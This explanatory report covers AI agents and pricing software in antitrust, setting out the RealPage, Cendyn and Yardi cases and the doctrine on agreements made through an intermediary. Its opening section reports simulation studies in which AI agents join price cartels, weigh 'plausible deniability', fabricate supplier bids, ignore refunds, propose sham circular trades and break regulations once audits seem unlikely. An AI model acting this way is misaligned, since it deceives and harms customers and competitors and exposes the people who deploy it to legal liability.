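Models differ widely in how often they misbehave, so choosing a model also means choosing how much misconduct to risk. In the Arena emails, the misaligned share ranged from 3.5% to 38.1% depending on the model, and a model's ability to make money did not predict its share. Newer models have not behaved steadily better. Andon Labs' *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* (2026) reports that Claude Opus 4.8 joined price cartels less often than earlier Claude models and performed worse as a business. Two weeks later, the company tested Claude Fable 5 in other business simulations, where it formed cartels in 9 of 12 runs, compared with 4 of 12 for Opus 4.8.

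*Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* (Andon Labs, 2026) reports that Fable 5, in its reasoning, called price-fixing unethical and illegal "even in a simulation", but later in the same run considered an agreement that could pass as "market stabilization" with "plausible deniability". The model also refused to commit insurance fraud, even when the testers tried to make it. Andon Labs speculates that the model's limits depend more on how easily someone could detect an act than on how much harm the act does.

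These tests are games, and a model that knows nobody will get hurt may behave better with real customers. Fable 5 reasoned that it could skip a payment because the customers were "part of the simulation anyway", and some Vending-Bench prompts tell the model to do whatever it takes to maximise its bank balance, which goes further than an ordinary profit goal. But models behave very differently under the same conditions. GPT-5.5 never accepted an invitation to collude and still finished ahead of Fable 5, so cheating is not necessary to do well in the game. TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks* (2026) reports that Claude Opus 5 set a Vending-Bench record in the summer while fabricating supplier bids and ignoring refunds. An owner who compares models only by their final balance may pick a dishonest one without looking at how it earned the money.

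The choice of target also matters. *CoffeeBench* (Sugiura, Hattori et al., 2026) simulates a coffee trade with two farmers, two roasters and two retailers, each run by an AI agent. In one test, both roasters had the same revenue target. GPT-6 Astra ran one of them and proposed that the rivals sell goods back and forth at inflated prices, so that both could book revenue from trades with no commercial purpose. Human managers under pressure to meet targets commit the same kind of accounting fraud. Claude Sonnet 5.5 refused every such proposal, but other models running the rival roaster often accepted.

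In the main test the goal was net income, and the simulation's accounting removed most of the gain from such circular trades. A sales director who sets a revenue target can therefore, without thinking of fraud, create a temptation that a well-measured profit target largely avoids. An agent can refuse to cheat and still perform well, as Claude Sonnet 5.5 did in the main test, where it earned the highest average net income, $15,925 over 90 simulated days.

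### Adding a rule to the goal

A deployer can tell the agent what the law requires. In *Why Do AI Agents Break Rules?*, Okamoto, Erol and Erol (2026) tested how much this helps, using twelve models, most of them open-weight models of the kind that companies adapt for internal use. Each model acted as a purchasing assistant, was told to watch costs, and had to recommend a supplier of toner cartridges. The cheapest supplier with an environmental certificate charged $5,200, and the cheapest without one charged $2,800.

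When the researchers told the models that a state regulation "now requires" certified suppliers, ten of the twelve complied every time. The researchers then added that an audit was unlikely and the fine was $2,400, exactly the difference between the two prices. Compliance fell to 34% for Gemini 3 Flash and 48% for Gemma 4, though five models still complied every time. The models that complied less often apparently treated the fine as just another cost, and because an audit was unlikely, the expected fine was less than the savings from breaking the rule.

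Softer wording had a similar effect. When the prompt only mentioned that the state had enacted a regulation covering such purchases, Gemini 3 Flash chose a certified supplier 40% of the time and GLM 4.7 Flash 19%. Requests from managers to save money also led to violations. A company could therefore put the law in the prompt, add a few accurate remarks about enforcement and budgets, and still get the cheap supplier. It could later use the prompt as evidence that it had told the agent about the rule.

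In 94% of more than 6,000 violations, the model's stated reasoning mentioned the rule it went on to break. If a company keeps these explanations, they might be used against it as written evidence that its software mentioned the law and then broke it.

*Frontier agents don't comply with standards, even when instructed to* is more pessimistic about instructions. It describes tests of 16 models in simulated workplaces where European AI and data-protection law applied. The models took actions that their makers' usage policies forbid in between 2% (Claude Opus 4.8) and 79% (Grok 4.3) of runs, and nine did so in most runs. The paper concludes that deployers cannot make agents comply by instructing them. That seems too strong for a simple purchasing rule, which most of Okamoto's models followed perfectly until someone mentioned the odds of an audit. It is more plausible where the agent has to recognise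 for itself that a law applies.

Results like these also make it harder to claim ignorance. A shopkeeper who gives an agent a profit target may not know that it might fix prices. But if she has read that the same model formed cartels in nine of twelve trials, she knows of a risk, and if the offence requires only recklessness, a prosecutor will ask why she left the agent unsupervised.

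## How RealPage's software set rents from rivals' data

Competing firms can end up with coordinated prices without anyone proposing it if they all send their confidential figures to one vendor and let its software recommend what to charge. This leaves no written proposal, unlike an AI agent's email to a competitor about raising prices. The US Justice Department and several states accuse RealPage, a Texas company, of running such an arrangement for apartment rents.

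The Department of Justice's Federal Register notice, *United States of America et al. v. RealPage, Inc. et al* (2025), contains the amended complaint of January 2025, which is the fullest public description of the system. The complaint is an accusation, and RealPage denies wrongdoing, but much of it quotes the companies' documents and sworn testimony.

### What went into the software

RealPage sold three pricing programs. YieldStar and its successor, AI Revenue Management (AIRM), worked in similar ways and covered about 3 million apartments. The third, Lease Rent Options (LRO), relied mostly on competitor data that landlords entered themselves. RealPage put its share of the market for such software at 80% or more.

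Every night, YieldStar and AIRM collected data from each client's records. For each apartment, they took the rent after discounts, the length of the lease and whether it was new or a renewal. They also took the number of visitors and applicants, and the dates when apartments would become free. A rival can look up advertised rents, but listing sites don't show renewal rents, and a rival normally can't see what tenants ended up paying or how many leases will end in a given month.

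Landlords who never used the pricing programs also supplied data. Customers of RealPage's property management and benchmarking products agreed to let the pricing software use their figures, which gave it data on more than 16 million apartments. RealPage also made over 50,000 phone calls a month to ask landlords about occupancy, rents and discounts.

### One apartment's price

RealPage trained AIRM on millions of leases and applications to find general patterns of supply and demand, and repeated the training three or four times a year. The program applied largely the same patterns to every client's building, so two competing buildings facing the same fall in demand would tend to get similar advice.

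Suppose, with invented numbers, that the apartment manager has six two-bedroom apartments to fill and set yesterday's rent at $2,280.

1. The program selects similar buildings nearby and checks the rents on their signed leases. After smoothing, these run from $2,250 to $2,600.
2. It estimates how many of the six apartments she will fill at each rent, using her building's history and her competitors' leases. It expects six tenants at $2,150, five at any rent from $2,250 to $2,330, and four above that.
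3. To fill all six she would have to charge less than $2,250, and the program never recommends a rent below the bottom of the competitors' range. It reduces the target to five apartments and finds the highest rent that should still fill them, which is $2,330.
4. It converts this into a price for each apartment and each length of lease. One apartment has a good view, which adds $50. Many leases in her building and in competing ones will end in twelve months' time, so the program adds $20 to a twelve-month lease to steer tenants towards other dates.

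The apartment with the view is listed at $2,400. It would have been $2,200 if the software had chosen the rent that would fill all six apartments and had not added a charge because many other leases end around the same date.

RealPage calls the third step revenue protection. In this example it loses the landlord money, at least at first, because five apartments at $2,330 bring in $11,650 a month and six at $2,150 bring in $12,900. A landlord acting alone would have a reason to cut the rent. Refusing to cut it makes more sense if competitors refuse too, though there can also be an innocent reason, because the landlord may find a better-paying tenant for the empty apartment next month. In other cases the program may calculate that a higher rent will earn more even with an empty apartment. When one landlord complained that rents were not falling, RealPage explained that the model projected more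 revenue from leasing "fewer units at higher prices".

Other rules also favoured increases. Once a landlord had filled its target number of apartments of one type, the program recommended competitors' highest rent for the rest, however low the previous rent had been. Before 2022, it used 95% of the building's own recent maximum. If the program calculated that today's best price would earn less than yesterday's, it recommended the recent average instead of a cut. The adjustment for lease expiry dates could raise a rent but never lower it.

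### Accepting a rent and refusing one

Landlords could refuse a recommendation, but refusing took more work than accepting. RealPage asked property managers to review the day's recommended rents by 9:30 each morning. A manager could accept them all at once, but had to refuse them one at a time and justify each refusal with something the model could not take into account, such as building work next door. Her explanation went to a pricing adviser at RealPage, or sometimes to a revenue manager at her own company whom RealPage had certified. If she wanted to cut a rent that the program recommended raising, the adviser took the dispute to her supervisor.

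A setting called auto-accept approved recommended rent changes without a click from the landlord, by default up to 3% a day and 8% a week. The increase from $2,280 to $2,330 is 2.2%, so it would take effect without anyone at the landlord looking at it. RealPage told its staff to confirm that new clients had the setting switched on, and said in internal training that the long-term aim was for clients to "accept all recommendations". Advisers encouraged reluctant landlords to turn it on with a limit of zero. At that limit it accepted nothing, but the adviser then only had to persuade the client to raise the limit.

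Refusing the recommended rent did not always remove competitors' data from the price. If the manager insisted on $2,150, the program would still add $20 for a twelve-month lease, because it applied the expiry adjustment to whatever rent she entered. That adjustment used competitors' future vacancies if the landlord had turned on an option called market seasonality, which RealPage strongly recommended.

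Between January 2017 and June 2023, landlords set rents for new leases within 1% of RealPage's recommendation 40% to 50% of the time. The Department of Justice prefers a looser measure, by which more than 85% of final rents were within 5%. Neither number measures the software's influence on rents well. A manager who ignored the recommendation might still end up within 5% of it on most days, if both started from the current rent. A manager who rejected a recommended $50 increase might have raised the rent by $25 because of the recommendation.

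### What a landlord could see

For each type of apartment, the software showed the manager in this example a chart with the smoothed lowest and highest rents among similar buildings, and where her own rent fell between them. She could review the list of those buildings and ask RealPage to add or remove some. She could also see the value of a balcony or a washing machine, as estimated from competitors' figures.

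But she could not see the individual leases behind the chart, or what any one competitor had charged a particular tenant. She also couldn't turn off revenue protection or change the threshold for the charge on crowded expiry dates.

So a manager could truthfully swear that nobody had shown her a competitor's lease. The department argues that nobody needed to, because the software used the leases on her behalf. Her company would find it much harder to deny knowing where the data came from. RealPage advertised its access to competitors' signed leases as a selling point and covered it in client training. A revenue management director at Greystar, the largest US landlord, testified that she understood competing landlords' data went into a common pool. The person who clicked on the rents each morning may have known less than the director who chose the program, and a firm may be tempted to offer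 that person as its witness.

### What the companies understood about the effect

The complaint quotes a RealPage vice president who saw a "greater good in everybody succeeding versus essentially trying to compete against one another". He expected landlords to "likely move in unison versus against each other" if enough of them used the software. An executive who compared buildings that used YieldStar in 2020 found their trends "eerily similar".

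RealPage's staff also seem to have known that using rivals' leases was legally risky. A 2018 training presentation told users of LRO that RealPage would not fill in competitors' rents for them because "that could be considered price collusion". The department argues that YieldStar and AIRM did the same thing automatically. A director at Cushman & Wakefield, a large property manager, told a client that one of RealPage's benchmarking tools, which drew on the same database, hid competitors' names because of "potential pricing collusion".

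The most damaging remark came from a potential client, who told RealPage that he liked a product because its algorithm used other subscribers' proprietary data, and added, "That's classic price fixing". The remark may be weaker evidence than it looks, because one passage of the complaint presents it as a comment on AIRM, while another says it concerned a different RealPage product.

These quotations are good evidence that people knew the software used competitors' data and that they expected rents to rise together. They are weaker evidence that the landlords had agreed on anything with one another, which is a separate legal question.

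Landlords came closer to an agreement at RealPage's monthly user meetings. In the written chat at a meeting in May 2021, representatives of fifteen landlords spent about fifteen minutes describing their plans for renewal increases and for concessions (discounts such as a free month's rent), with comments like "increasing, back to normal" and "no concessions". A representative of Willow Bridge, another large property manager, asked, "Are we deciding as a group to remove hesitation? :)". The attendee from LivCor, a landlord owned by Blackstone, testified that similar discussions took place many times between 2020 and mid-2022. RealPage says it did not record these meetings. In late 2022, after press reports about the software, it began telling participants not to discuss prices.

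Landlords also contacted one another directly. In Minnesota, a Greystar manager mentioned that someone had held back from sharing information because of price-fixing laws. A manager at Cushman & Wakefield replied, "Price fixing laws huh? That's a new one!" and offered to keep sharing. This kind of evidence does not depend on the algorithm. A landlord that used the same software but attended no meetings and called no competitors would have much better deniability than the landlords in this case.

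### RealPage's answers

RealPage replies that landlords decide their own rents and do not have to follow its recommendations. Its lawyer, Stephen Weissman, also argues that the software's use of nonpublic data has led to lower rents and fewer vacancies, as The MortgagePoint reported in *RealPage Agrees to Settle Antitrust Lawsuit With DOJ Over Rent Algorithm* (2025). He says the data were aggregated and anonymised, and included the rents tenants actually paid, which are typically lower than advertised rents. His argument is plausible, because a program that used only advertised rents could overestimate what competitors were charging, but it does not explain why the program would not recommend rents below competitors' lowest.

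The company has also blamed high rents on a housing shortage. A shortage surely explains much of the rise, but coordination among landlords could push rents up further, and a tenant couldn't tell from the rent how much each contributed.

RealPage also argues that the government had already examined the software. Bloomberg Government's *Thoma Bravo's RealPage Sued by US in Rental Collusion Case* reports the company's position that its products work basically as they did when the department reviewed them some years earlier. That would make it harder to accuse the company of hiding anything. But according to the complaint, RealPage introduced AIRM in 2020 and changed the program in 2022 to match competitors' highest rents once a building had met its target.

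### How much the software raised rents

*Algorithmic Pricing in Multifamily Rentals* (Calder-Wang and Kim, 2026) is the most detailed study. Calder-Wang and Kim collected records of which management companies had adopted pricing software between 2005 and 2019 and matched them with rents and occupancy in individual buildings. Adopters responded more quickly to the market, charging lower rents in downturns and higher rents in recoveries. This supports RealPage's claim that the software sometimes lowers rents.

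But a landlord that reacts quickly may still be coordinating with others. To test for this, Calder-Wang and Kim estimated how renters choose among buildings and compared explanations of the rents charged. If landlords compete, each one risks losing tenants to every other building when it raises its rent. If users of the same software maximise their joint profit, they can all charge more, because a tenant who moves between their buildings is no loss to the group. The joint-profit explanation fitted the data better. It implies an average markup of $25 a month on 4.2 million apartments, or about $1.3 billion a year.

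That conclusion depends on how landlords without the software set their rents. In a 2023 version of the paper, the test favoured coordination only if those landlords priced efficiently. The two economists considered those landlords somewhat unsophisticated, so they did not assume this. The data also end before AIRM came into use, so they provide little evidence about the newer program or about rents after the pandemic.

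The White House Council of Economic Advisers published a larger estimate in December. *The Cost of Anticompetitive Pricing Algorithms in Rental Housing* (2024) put the cost of coordination at about $70 a month for renters in apartments that use the software, or a total of $3.8 billion in 2023. The council's economists estimated that RealPage's programs priced nearly one in four apartments in multifamily buildings. They deliberately left out any benefit from more responsive prices.

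Their method uses elasticity, the percentage of renters a landlord loses when it raises the rent by 1%. The Council of Economic Advisers' *Appendix for CEA Issue Brief* (2024) takes two figures from Calder-Wang and Kim. A building that raises its rent by 1% on its own loses 4.79% of its renters because they go elsewhere, but if all buildings do so together, they lose only 1.93%. The economists assumed that the elasticity for software users in a city falls between these two figures, depending on how many apartments use the software.

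A simplified version of the calculation shows how this raises rents. Where a quarter of apartments use the software, the figure is

4.79 − 0.25 × (4.79 − 1.93) = 4.08

In the textbook model, a landlord maximises profit by setting its margin over costs, as a share of rent, at 1 divided by the elasticity. The margin therefore rises from 20.9% to 24.5%, so the rent rises by about 5%, or roughly $73 on a rent of $1,500.

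The economists assumed that the software's users coordinate and estimated what that would cost, so their estimate is not evidence that coordination happens. They also acknowledge that in reality elasticity would change with the level of rents and with how landlords outside the group respond. Calder-Wang and Kim's smaller figure is more informative about whether coordination happened, although the White House estimate reflects a period in which more landlords used the software.

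*Information Sharing vs. Collusive Coordination*, a preliminary draft by Calder-Wang, Igami and colleagues (2026), points out that pooling data can change prices even among landlords who compete. A landlord who learns from rivals' leases that demand is strong will independently raise her rent. The evidence is therefore hard to interpret, because a rent increase that follows the adoption of the software could come from this information effect, from collusion or from both.

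An article from PYMNTS presents Froeb, Tschantz and Sokol's argument that full buildings can explain why Calder-Wang and Kim's number is small. A building with few vacancies can't take in many of the renters who leave a competitor after a rent increase, so the competitor gains little by coordinating with it. They also note a landlord who fills an apartment today gives up the chance of a better-paying tenant later, which makes the empty $2,400 apartment weaker evidence of collusion than it first appears.

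The plan for dividing settlement money in the tenants' lawsuit uses estimated overcharges of 2% to 13%, depending on the local market, according to IBTimes UK's *Paid Rent Between 2018 and 2025*. On a rent of $1,500, that would be $30 to $195 a month, but no court has found that landlords overcharged by these amounts.

### The settlement with RealPage

The Justice Department and a group of states sued RealPage in August 2024 and added six landlords as defendants in January 2025. In November 2025 the department and RealPage proposed a consent judgment, a settlement that a court can enforce. Dixon (2026), in *NC Judge OKs DOJ, RealPage Deal In Antitrust Suit*, reported the judge's approval on 19 May 2026. RealPage paid no damages and admitted no wrongdoing.

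The Department of Justice's *Competitive Impact Statement* (2025) explains that the settlement terms set different rules for the data the software uses to price a particular apartment and the data RealPage uses to train its models.

- When it recommends a rent, the software generally may not use competitors' nonpublic data. There are narrow exceptions, such as borrowing figures from a different metropolitan area for a new building with no history.
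- In training, RealPage may use nonpublic data only if they are at least twelve months old and do not come from leases still in force. Its existing models may not distinguish areas smaller than a state, and new ones may not distinguish areas within the country at all.
- Landlords must set their own auto-accept limits, and any limits on price changes must apply equally to increases and cuts. RealPage may not require or reward the acceptance of a recommendation.
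- RealPage may not discuss pricing strategies with landlords at its meetings on the software, or market trends based on nonpublic data.
- A monitor will check compliance for three years, with a possible extension of 18 months. The judgment lasts seven years, though the department can end it after four.

Under these rules, the manager's program could no longer take its $2,250 minimum from competitors' signed leases, or add $20 because competitors' leases would soon expire. It could still use older leases to estimate how renters tend to respond to prices. In *AAI Tunney Act Comments United States v. RealPage* (2026), the American Antitrust Institute asked how the terms would stop RealPage from setting common pricing rules, and how much data entered by owners the company could still use. The concern about common rules is reasonable, because competitors who use the same model may respond alike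 even without fresh data about one another. After considering eight public comments, the department stood by the settlement.

The judgment does not decide whether the old software was illegal, and tenants cannot use it as ready-made proof in their own lawsuits. RealPage's lawyer, Weissman, presented it as the government's willingness "to bless the legality" of the company's past and planned product changes, in a statement quoted in REBusinessOnline's *Justice Department, RealPage Settle Lawsuit Over Use of Revenue Management Software*.

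### Settlements with landlords

Greystar settled with the Justice Department in August 2025, and a judge approved the deal in March 2026. Courthouse News reported that Greystar had separately agreed to pay nine states $7 million, subject to the court's approval. LivCor also agreed to pay nine states the same amount. The judge entered that settlement in June 2026, according to MLex's *LivCor deal with states approved by US judge in RealPage litigation* (2026). The department had announced a separate proposed judgment against LivCor in January.

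The Department of Justice proposed a settlement on 6 July 2026 with Willow Bridge, which manages more than 240,000 apartments and has its own pricing software. The department's *Competitive Impact Statement* (2026) sets out the terms. They are stricter than RealPage's in one respect, because Willow Bridge may not use outsiders' nonpublic data of any age, even for training. It also may not pool data from the different owners whose buildings it manages or attend RealPage's user meetings. If it buys pricing software from another company, it must accept a monitor unless the vendor certifies that the product meets the limits on data. That certificate makes it harder for a landlord to say that it never asked what its vendor's software did.

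Tenants obtained much more money in a separate class action in Tennessee. On 15 October 2026 the court approved 37 settlements with 41 defendants, worth a total of $359,925,000, according to *RealPage Federal Antitrust Class Action* by Robins Kaplan, one of the law firms representing the tenants. The settlements cover rent paid between October 2018 and November 2025, and tenants can claim until 29 January 2027. About $222 million will remain after lawyers' fees and other approved deductions, but the cost of administering the claims has yet to be subtracted. The companies that settled deny wrongdoing, and the court did not rule on whether they broke the law.

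### What is still in court

RealPage itself remains a defendant in the tenants' lawsuit, and the tenants still have to prove their case against it, though reports differ on whether the case is over. *Realpage rent-pricing case wraps with nearly $360M to renters* (Strupp, 2026) describes the lawsuit as settled, but the court order it quotes dismisses the case only "as to the Settling Defendants". IBTimes UK describes all 41 of these as landlords or property managers, and reports that the claims against RealPage and the other companies that did not settle continue. Ten days before the settlement approval, tenants asked the court to let them pursue claims over RealPage's software as a class (Monterose, 2026, *Renters Seek Class Cert. For RealPage Antitrust Suit*).

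Oregon and eight other states are still suing RealPage despite the federal settlement. In October 2026 a judge refused to dismiss their lawsuit, according to the Oregon Attorney General's *Court Sides with Attorney General Rayfield* (2026). The ruling does not establish that RealPage broke the law. The states want a court order to stop RealPage and property managers from sharing private information and coordinating rents.

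The District of Columbia has separately sued RealPage and several landlords. The jury trial was set for 29 March 2027, but the judge has cancelled that date, as Monterose (2026) reported on 2 November in *RealPage, Landlords Get DC Antitrust Trial Delayed*.

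## Proving an agreement when each firm dealt only with the software

Every landlord who used RealPage's programs had a contract with RealPage, but none needed a contract with nearby competitors, and some may never have spoken to them. This matters because Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main US law against price-fixing, prohibits contracts, combinations and conspiracies that unreasonably restrain trade, and courts read those words as requiring an agreement.

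If a landlord raises her rents by $50 and the landlord opposite notices and does the same, their tenants are worse off, but neither landlord has broken Section 1, because each decided alone. Economists call it tacit collusion when competitors keep prices high for years just by reacting to one another. If the two landlords had agreed on the $50 over the phone, they would have committed a crime. The rents are identical in both cases, so nobody can tell from them whether the landlords agreed. A firm that takes its prices from shared software can therefore deny both knowing how the program works and having agreed on anything with a competitor.

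### Hub, spokes and rim

Competitors can agree without saying so. In *Interstate Circuit v. United States* (1939), a cinema operator sent the same letter to eight film distributors, demanding that they impose restrictions on other cinemas, such as a minimum ticket price. The letter named all eight, so each could see who else had received it, and they largely went along with the demand. The Supreme Court held that this was enough to show an agreement, because the distributors knew that the plan called for joint action and took part in it. US antitrust agencies apply the same reasoning to software. According to Arnold & Porter's *Antitrust Implications of Algorithmic Pricing* (2025), they argue that a vendor's invitation to act together, followed by conduct such as signing up for its program, can establish a violation without any direct agreement among the customers.

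Lawyers picture such an arrangement as a wheel. The hub is the intermediary, the spokes are the competitors who deal with it, and the rim is the agreement among the competitors. In *Cornish-Adebiyi v. Caesars Entertainment, Inc.* (2026), the Third Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers New Jersey, explains that the legal test depends on whether there is a rim. Price-fixing among competitors is illegal per se, meaning that a court presumes the harm and will not consider evidence that the prices were reasonable or the software efficient. Without a rim, there are only separate contracts between a vendor and its customers, which courts usually judge under the rule of reason. The plaintiff must then define a market and show that the contracts harmed competition in it, and the defendant may respond that the benefits were greater.

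Plaintiffs who have no letter with eight names on it usually start from parallel conduct, such as ten landlords raising rents in the same month. This isn't enough, because all ten may have reacted to the same shortage. Courts therefore look for "plus factors", which are additional facts that point to an agreement. The Third Circuit lists three kinds:

- a motive to fix prices
- conduct that would make no sense for a firm in a competitive market
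- traditional evidence of conspiracy, such as competitors exchanging assurances

In a market with only a few sellers, a motive to keep prices high and a decision not to cut them are weak evidence of an agreement. All the sellers would like high prices, and each may decide against a price cut simply because it expects the others to match it.

### One hotel program in two appeals courts

Two groups of hotel guests sued over the same pricing software, GuestREV, which Rainmaker developed and Cendyn took over in 2019. Caesars was a defendant in both cases. Trial judges dismissed both complaints at the outset, so each appeals court had to assume that the guests' factual allegations were true and ask whether they amounted to a violation. Neither court examined the software or decided whether any hotel had colluded.

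The first case, *Gibson v. Cendyn Group, LLC*, concerned hotels on the Las Vegas Strip. Guests originally claimed that the hotels had agreed among themselves to use Cendyn's software and follow its advice, but they dropped that claim on appeal. They kept a second claim, that the hotels' separate licences with Cendyn had together raised prices. The Ninth Circuit, the appeals court for the western states, upheld the dismissal in August 2025 (full text on FindLaw). Each licence required the hotel to pay and Cendyn to supply the software, but left the hotel free to set its own prices and buy other products.

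The Ninth Circuit compared Cendyn to a market-research firm. If such a firm told several hotels that their guests like to sleep late after a night at the casino, the hotels might all start charging for a later check-out, but they would still compete for each other's guests. On 20 April 2026, the Supreme Court declined to review the decision.

In the second case, guests of casino-hotels in Atlantic City did claim that the hotels had agreed to fix prices. The trial judge found no agreement among the hotels and dismissed the case. On 29 July 2026 the Third Circuit reversed the dismissal and sent the case back, noting that the guests would face a higher burden at the next stage.

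| | Las Vegas (*Gibson*) | Atlantic City (*Cornish-Adebiyi*) |
|---|---|---|
| Claim on appeal | Separate licences with Cendyn raised prices | The hotels agreed to fix prices through Cendyn |
| Nonpublic data | Each hotel supplied its own, but the guests did not allege that Cendyn used it to advise other hotels | The program processed each hotel's data along with its competitors' data |
| What the hotels knew | No claim of a shared understanding | Each knew that its rates drew on competitors' data, and that the competitors knew this too |
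| Acceptance of recommendations | 90%, according to Cendyn's marketing | 90%, again according to Cendyn |
| Refusing a recommendation | Required an override permission, but the complaint did not say who had one | Required an override meant only for "need and extreme circumstances", and Cendyn scored hotels on how often they used it |

The allegation about data probably mattered most. The Ninth Circuit said in a footnote that its analysis might change if the guests had alleged that Cendyn shared the hotels' confidential information. The Atlantic City guests did allege something similar, although the trial judge concluded that their complaint did not allege any pooling of data. The Third Circuit found the allegation in several paragraphs of the complaint, and said that asking for more detail would require the guests to explain Cendyn's proprietary software before they had been able to examine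 it.

### What each hotel knew about the others

Pooled data alone would not show that the hotels had agreed with one another. A hotel might know that its recommended rate reflects competitors' bookings but believe that the competitors don't know this. It would then be exploiting them, and would have no reason to expect them to keep their own prices up. The complaint in Atlantic City also alleges that each hotel knew where the figures came from and knew that the others knew too. If so, a hotel could keep its rates high and expect its competitors to do the same.

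This is also the part of the case a hotel can most easily deny. The guests point to trade publications and industry events from which the hotels could have learned who else used the software. They also allege that Cendyn told the hotels its algorithm would give them access to one another's data and produce much higher prices if they all adopted its platform. If the guests can find that statement in writing, it would come close to the letter in *Interstate Circuit*. If they can't, each hotel may say that it bought a forecasting tool and never considered who else used it.

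The 90% acceptance rate is only limited evidence of an agreement. The Third Circuit thought it supported an inference of agreement, while the Ninth Circuit observed that a hotel might accept the recommendations because it trusts them or finds it convenient. Both explanations are plausible, but a hotel with no competitors nearby might also accept 90% of the recommendations. The rate also comes from Cendyn's own publicity, and a vendor benefits from saying that customers like its advice.

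Both groups of hotels could override the software, and they argued that this final authority over prices protected them. The Third Circuit replied that competitors fix prices when they agree on them, whether or not they always stick to the agreement. It added that the claim might well fail if the hotels had routinely departed from the recommendations. The court in *Gibson*, the Las Vegas case, made much the same point in a footnote, writing that non-binding advice gives hotels no immunity if they have all agreed to follow it. Final authority helped the Las Vegas defendants only because there was no longer any claim of an agreement among them, and the court was asking whether the licence itself restricted what a hotel could charge. The court left open whether a firm restrains trade by handing over binding control of its prices.

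It can still matter whether a landlord actually uses its authority to reject the software's rents. *RealPage And Most Landlords Must Face NJ's Antitrust Claims* (Koenig, 2026) reported in May that a federal judge had let New Jersey's antitrust claims over RealPage proceed against most of the landlords. The judge did so because the state alleged that all but one landlord had largely ceded their pricing decisions to RealPage. A landlord that regularly rejects the software's rents, and keeps a record of doing so, therefore has a better defence than one that only had the authority to reject them.

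### Empty rooms as evidence

The Atlantic City complaint also relies on price changes. Between 2017 and 2019, the hotels' combined occupancy fell by 8% while their room revenue rose by about 22%. In 2022 they rented 5% fewer rooms than in 2019 and charged 25% more for them. Hard Rock, a defendant that opened only in 2018, did not fit the pattern.

An ordinary hotel may do well by renting fewer rooms at higher prices, but a casino-hotel that does this also loses the money that the missing guests would have gambled. The Third Circuit reasoned that a casino-hotel would therefore normally cut its rates to fill its rooms, and would keep rates high only if it knew that its competitors would do the same. A former Cendyn executive had urged hotels to avoid a "race to the bottom". The judges wrote that they could think of no explanation except collusion.

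That goes too far, because a casino might have discovered that guests who come for cheap rooms hardly gamble, and it would then raise its rates whatever its competitors did. The guests in Las Vegas had made a similar argument, that the software moved hotels from filling rooms to maximising profit. The Ninth Circuit dismissed it in a footnote, reasoning that firms normally try to maximise profit, and did not discuss gambling. The two courts therefore disagreed about whether the same change in strategy was suspicious.

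The defendants objected that the Atlantic City hotels had adopted the software too gradually, over fourteen years, to suggest a conspiracy. The Third Circuit answered that the plaintiffs alleged that all the hotels were using the software and delegating their pricing to it by mid-2018, not that the conspiracy began as each hotel signed up. The judges added that such software can change as competitors begin to contribute data, so hotels that bought it innocently could have begun to collude later.

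The two decisions do not formally conflict. In *Gibson*, the court held that buying the same advice is not a violation if there is no agreement among the buyers and no claim of shared data. The Third Circuit allowed a complaint to go ahead because it alleged both an agreement and shared data. But the judges clearly differ in how suspicious they are of shared pricing software, even though both cases concern largely the same program. Evidence about how it handled clients' data may eventually show that the Las Vegas guests could have alleged data sharing, or that the Atlantic City guests were wrong to allege it.

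### Spreadsheets and Bob

The International Center for Law & Economics, a research group that filed a brief supporting the hotels, asked how far such a theory would extend. It asked whether several petrol stations would break the law by using the same pricing formula in Excel spreadsheets. It raised the same question about retailers who buy the same firm's price surveys and manufacturers who set production with the same forecasting software.

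The Third Circuit accepted the warning against criminalising a whole industry's use of one program, but said that the examples left out most of what the guests had alleged. They alleged that the Atlantic City hotels sent confidential data to the hub, which combined the data and returned prices that took effect automatically, and that each hotel was confident the others would not undercut it. The petrol stations do none of this, and each can type its own costs into the formula and compete with the result.

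This is a good answer to the spreadsheet example but a weaker one to the surveys. A research firm may well collect confidential prices from retailers and sell them a summary, and the court did not say which of its distinguishing facts would also have to be present to establish an agreement among the retailers (the "rim"). Exchanging information is not illegal per se, so the retailers' liability would depend on what they did with the survey and what they expected of one another.

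The opinion ends with a test that Maureen Ohlhausen proposed in 2017, when she was acting chair of the Federal Trade Commission. She said that if "a guy named Bob" isn't allowed to collect confidential pricing strategies from every firm in a market and then tell them all what to charge, an algorithm probably isn't either.

The test is useful against a defendant who thinks software changes the rules, but it helps less in a disputed case because its premise is that Bob has everyone's secrets and advises everyone. A Bob who looked only at a hotel's own books and at competitors' advertised rates would resemble the tax adviser to whom the Ninth Circuit also compared Cendyn. Even if Bob had the secret data, a per se case would still need evidence that the hotels understood what he was doing for all of them.

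### Yardi and its source code

Yardi, another company that sells rent-setting software, has already shown one court how its program, Revenue IQ, works. Tenants in California alleged a "give to get" deal, in which landlords shared their confidential rents because they knew the program would use them to price competitors' apartments. The two sides agreed to start by investigating only whether Revenue IQ worked that way, and Yardi gave the tenants its source code.

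According to the Alameda County Superior Court's *Final Judgment* (2025), the code showed that Yardi's Revenue IQ cannot use the rents that one client enters to recommend a price to another. The software does use some competitors' rents, typically from three to five comparable buildings that the client chooses. Yardi gets some of these figures by having agents phone landlords and pose as prospective renters. One optional rule also uses nationwide trends to predict how many apartments a building will have available in 30 days.

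Judge Michael Markman considered the phone calls the opposite of a deal to share information, because the landlords did not know they were sharing any. He found "no rim", meaning no agreement among the landlords, and ruled for Yardi without a trial on 6 October 2025. The result is a little perverse, because a vendor that tricks landlords into revealing their rents leaves its clients with a better defence than one that asks permission.

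The tenants' second theory was that the landlords had accepted Yardi's invitation to adopt a common algorithm, whatever data it used. Judge Markman rejected this as well, relying partly on *Gibson*. He added that even if he was wrong, the rule of reason would probably apply to the theory. The tenants would then need to prove market power over rental housing across California, which he thought would be exceptionally difficult.

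A federal case against Yardi in Seattle, *Duffy v. Yardi*, has gone differently. In December 2024 Judge Robert Lasnik refused to dismiss it and held that the tenants had described a conspiracy that would be illegal per se, according to Morgan Lewis' *US District Court Denies Motion to Dismiss Algorithmic Pricing Antitrust Claims* (2024). MLex's *Yardi, multifamily property managers fail to get US antitrust claims dismissed* (2024) quotes him as writing that the landlords' use of an intermediary instead of a meeting "does not preclude the existence of an agreement".

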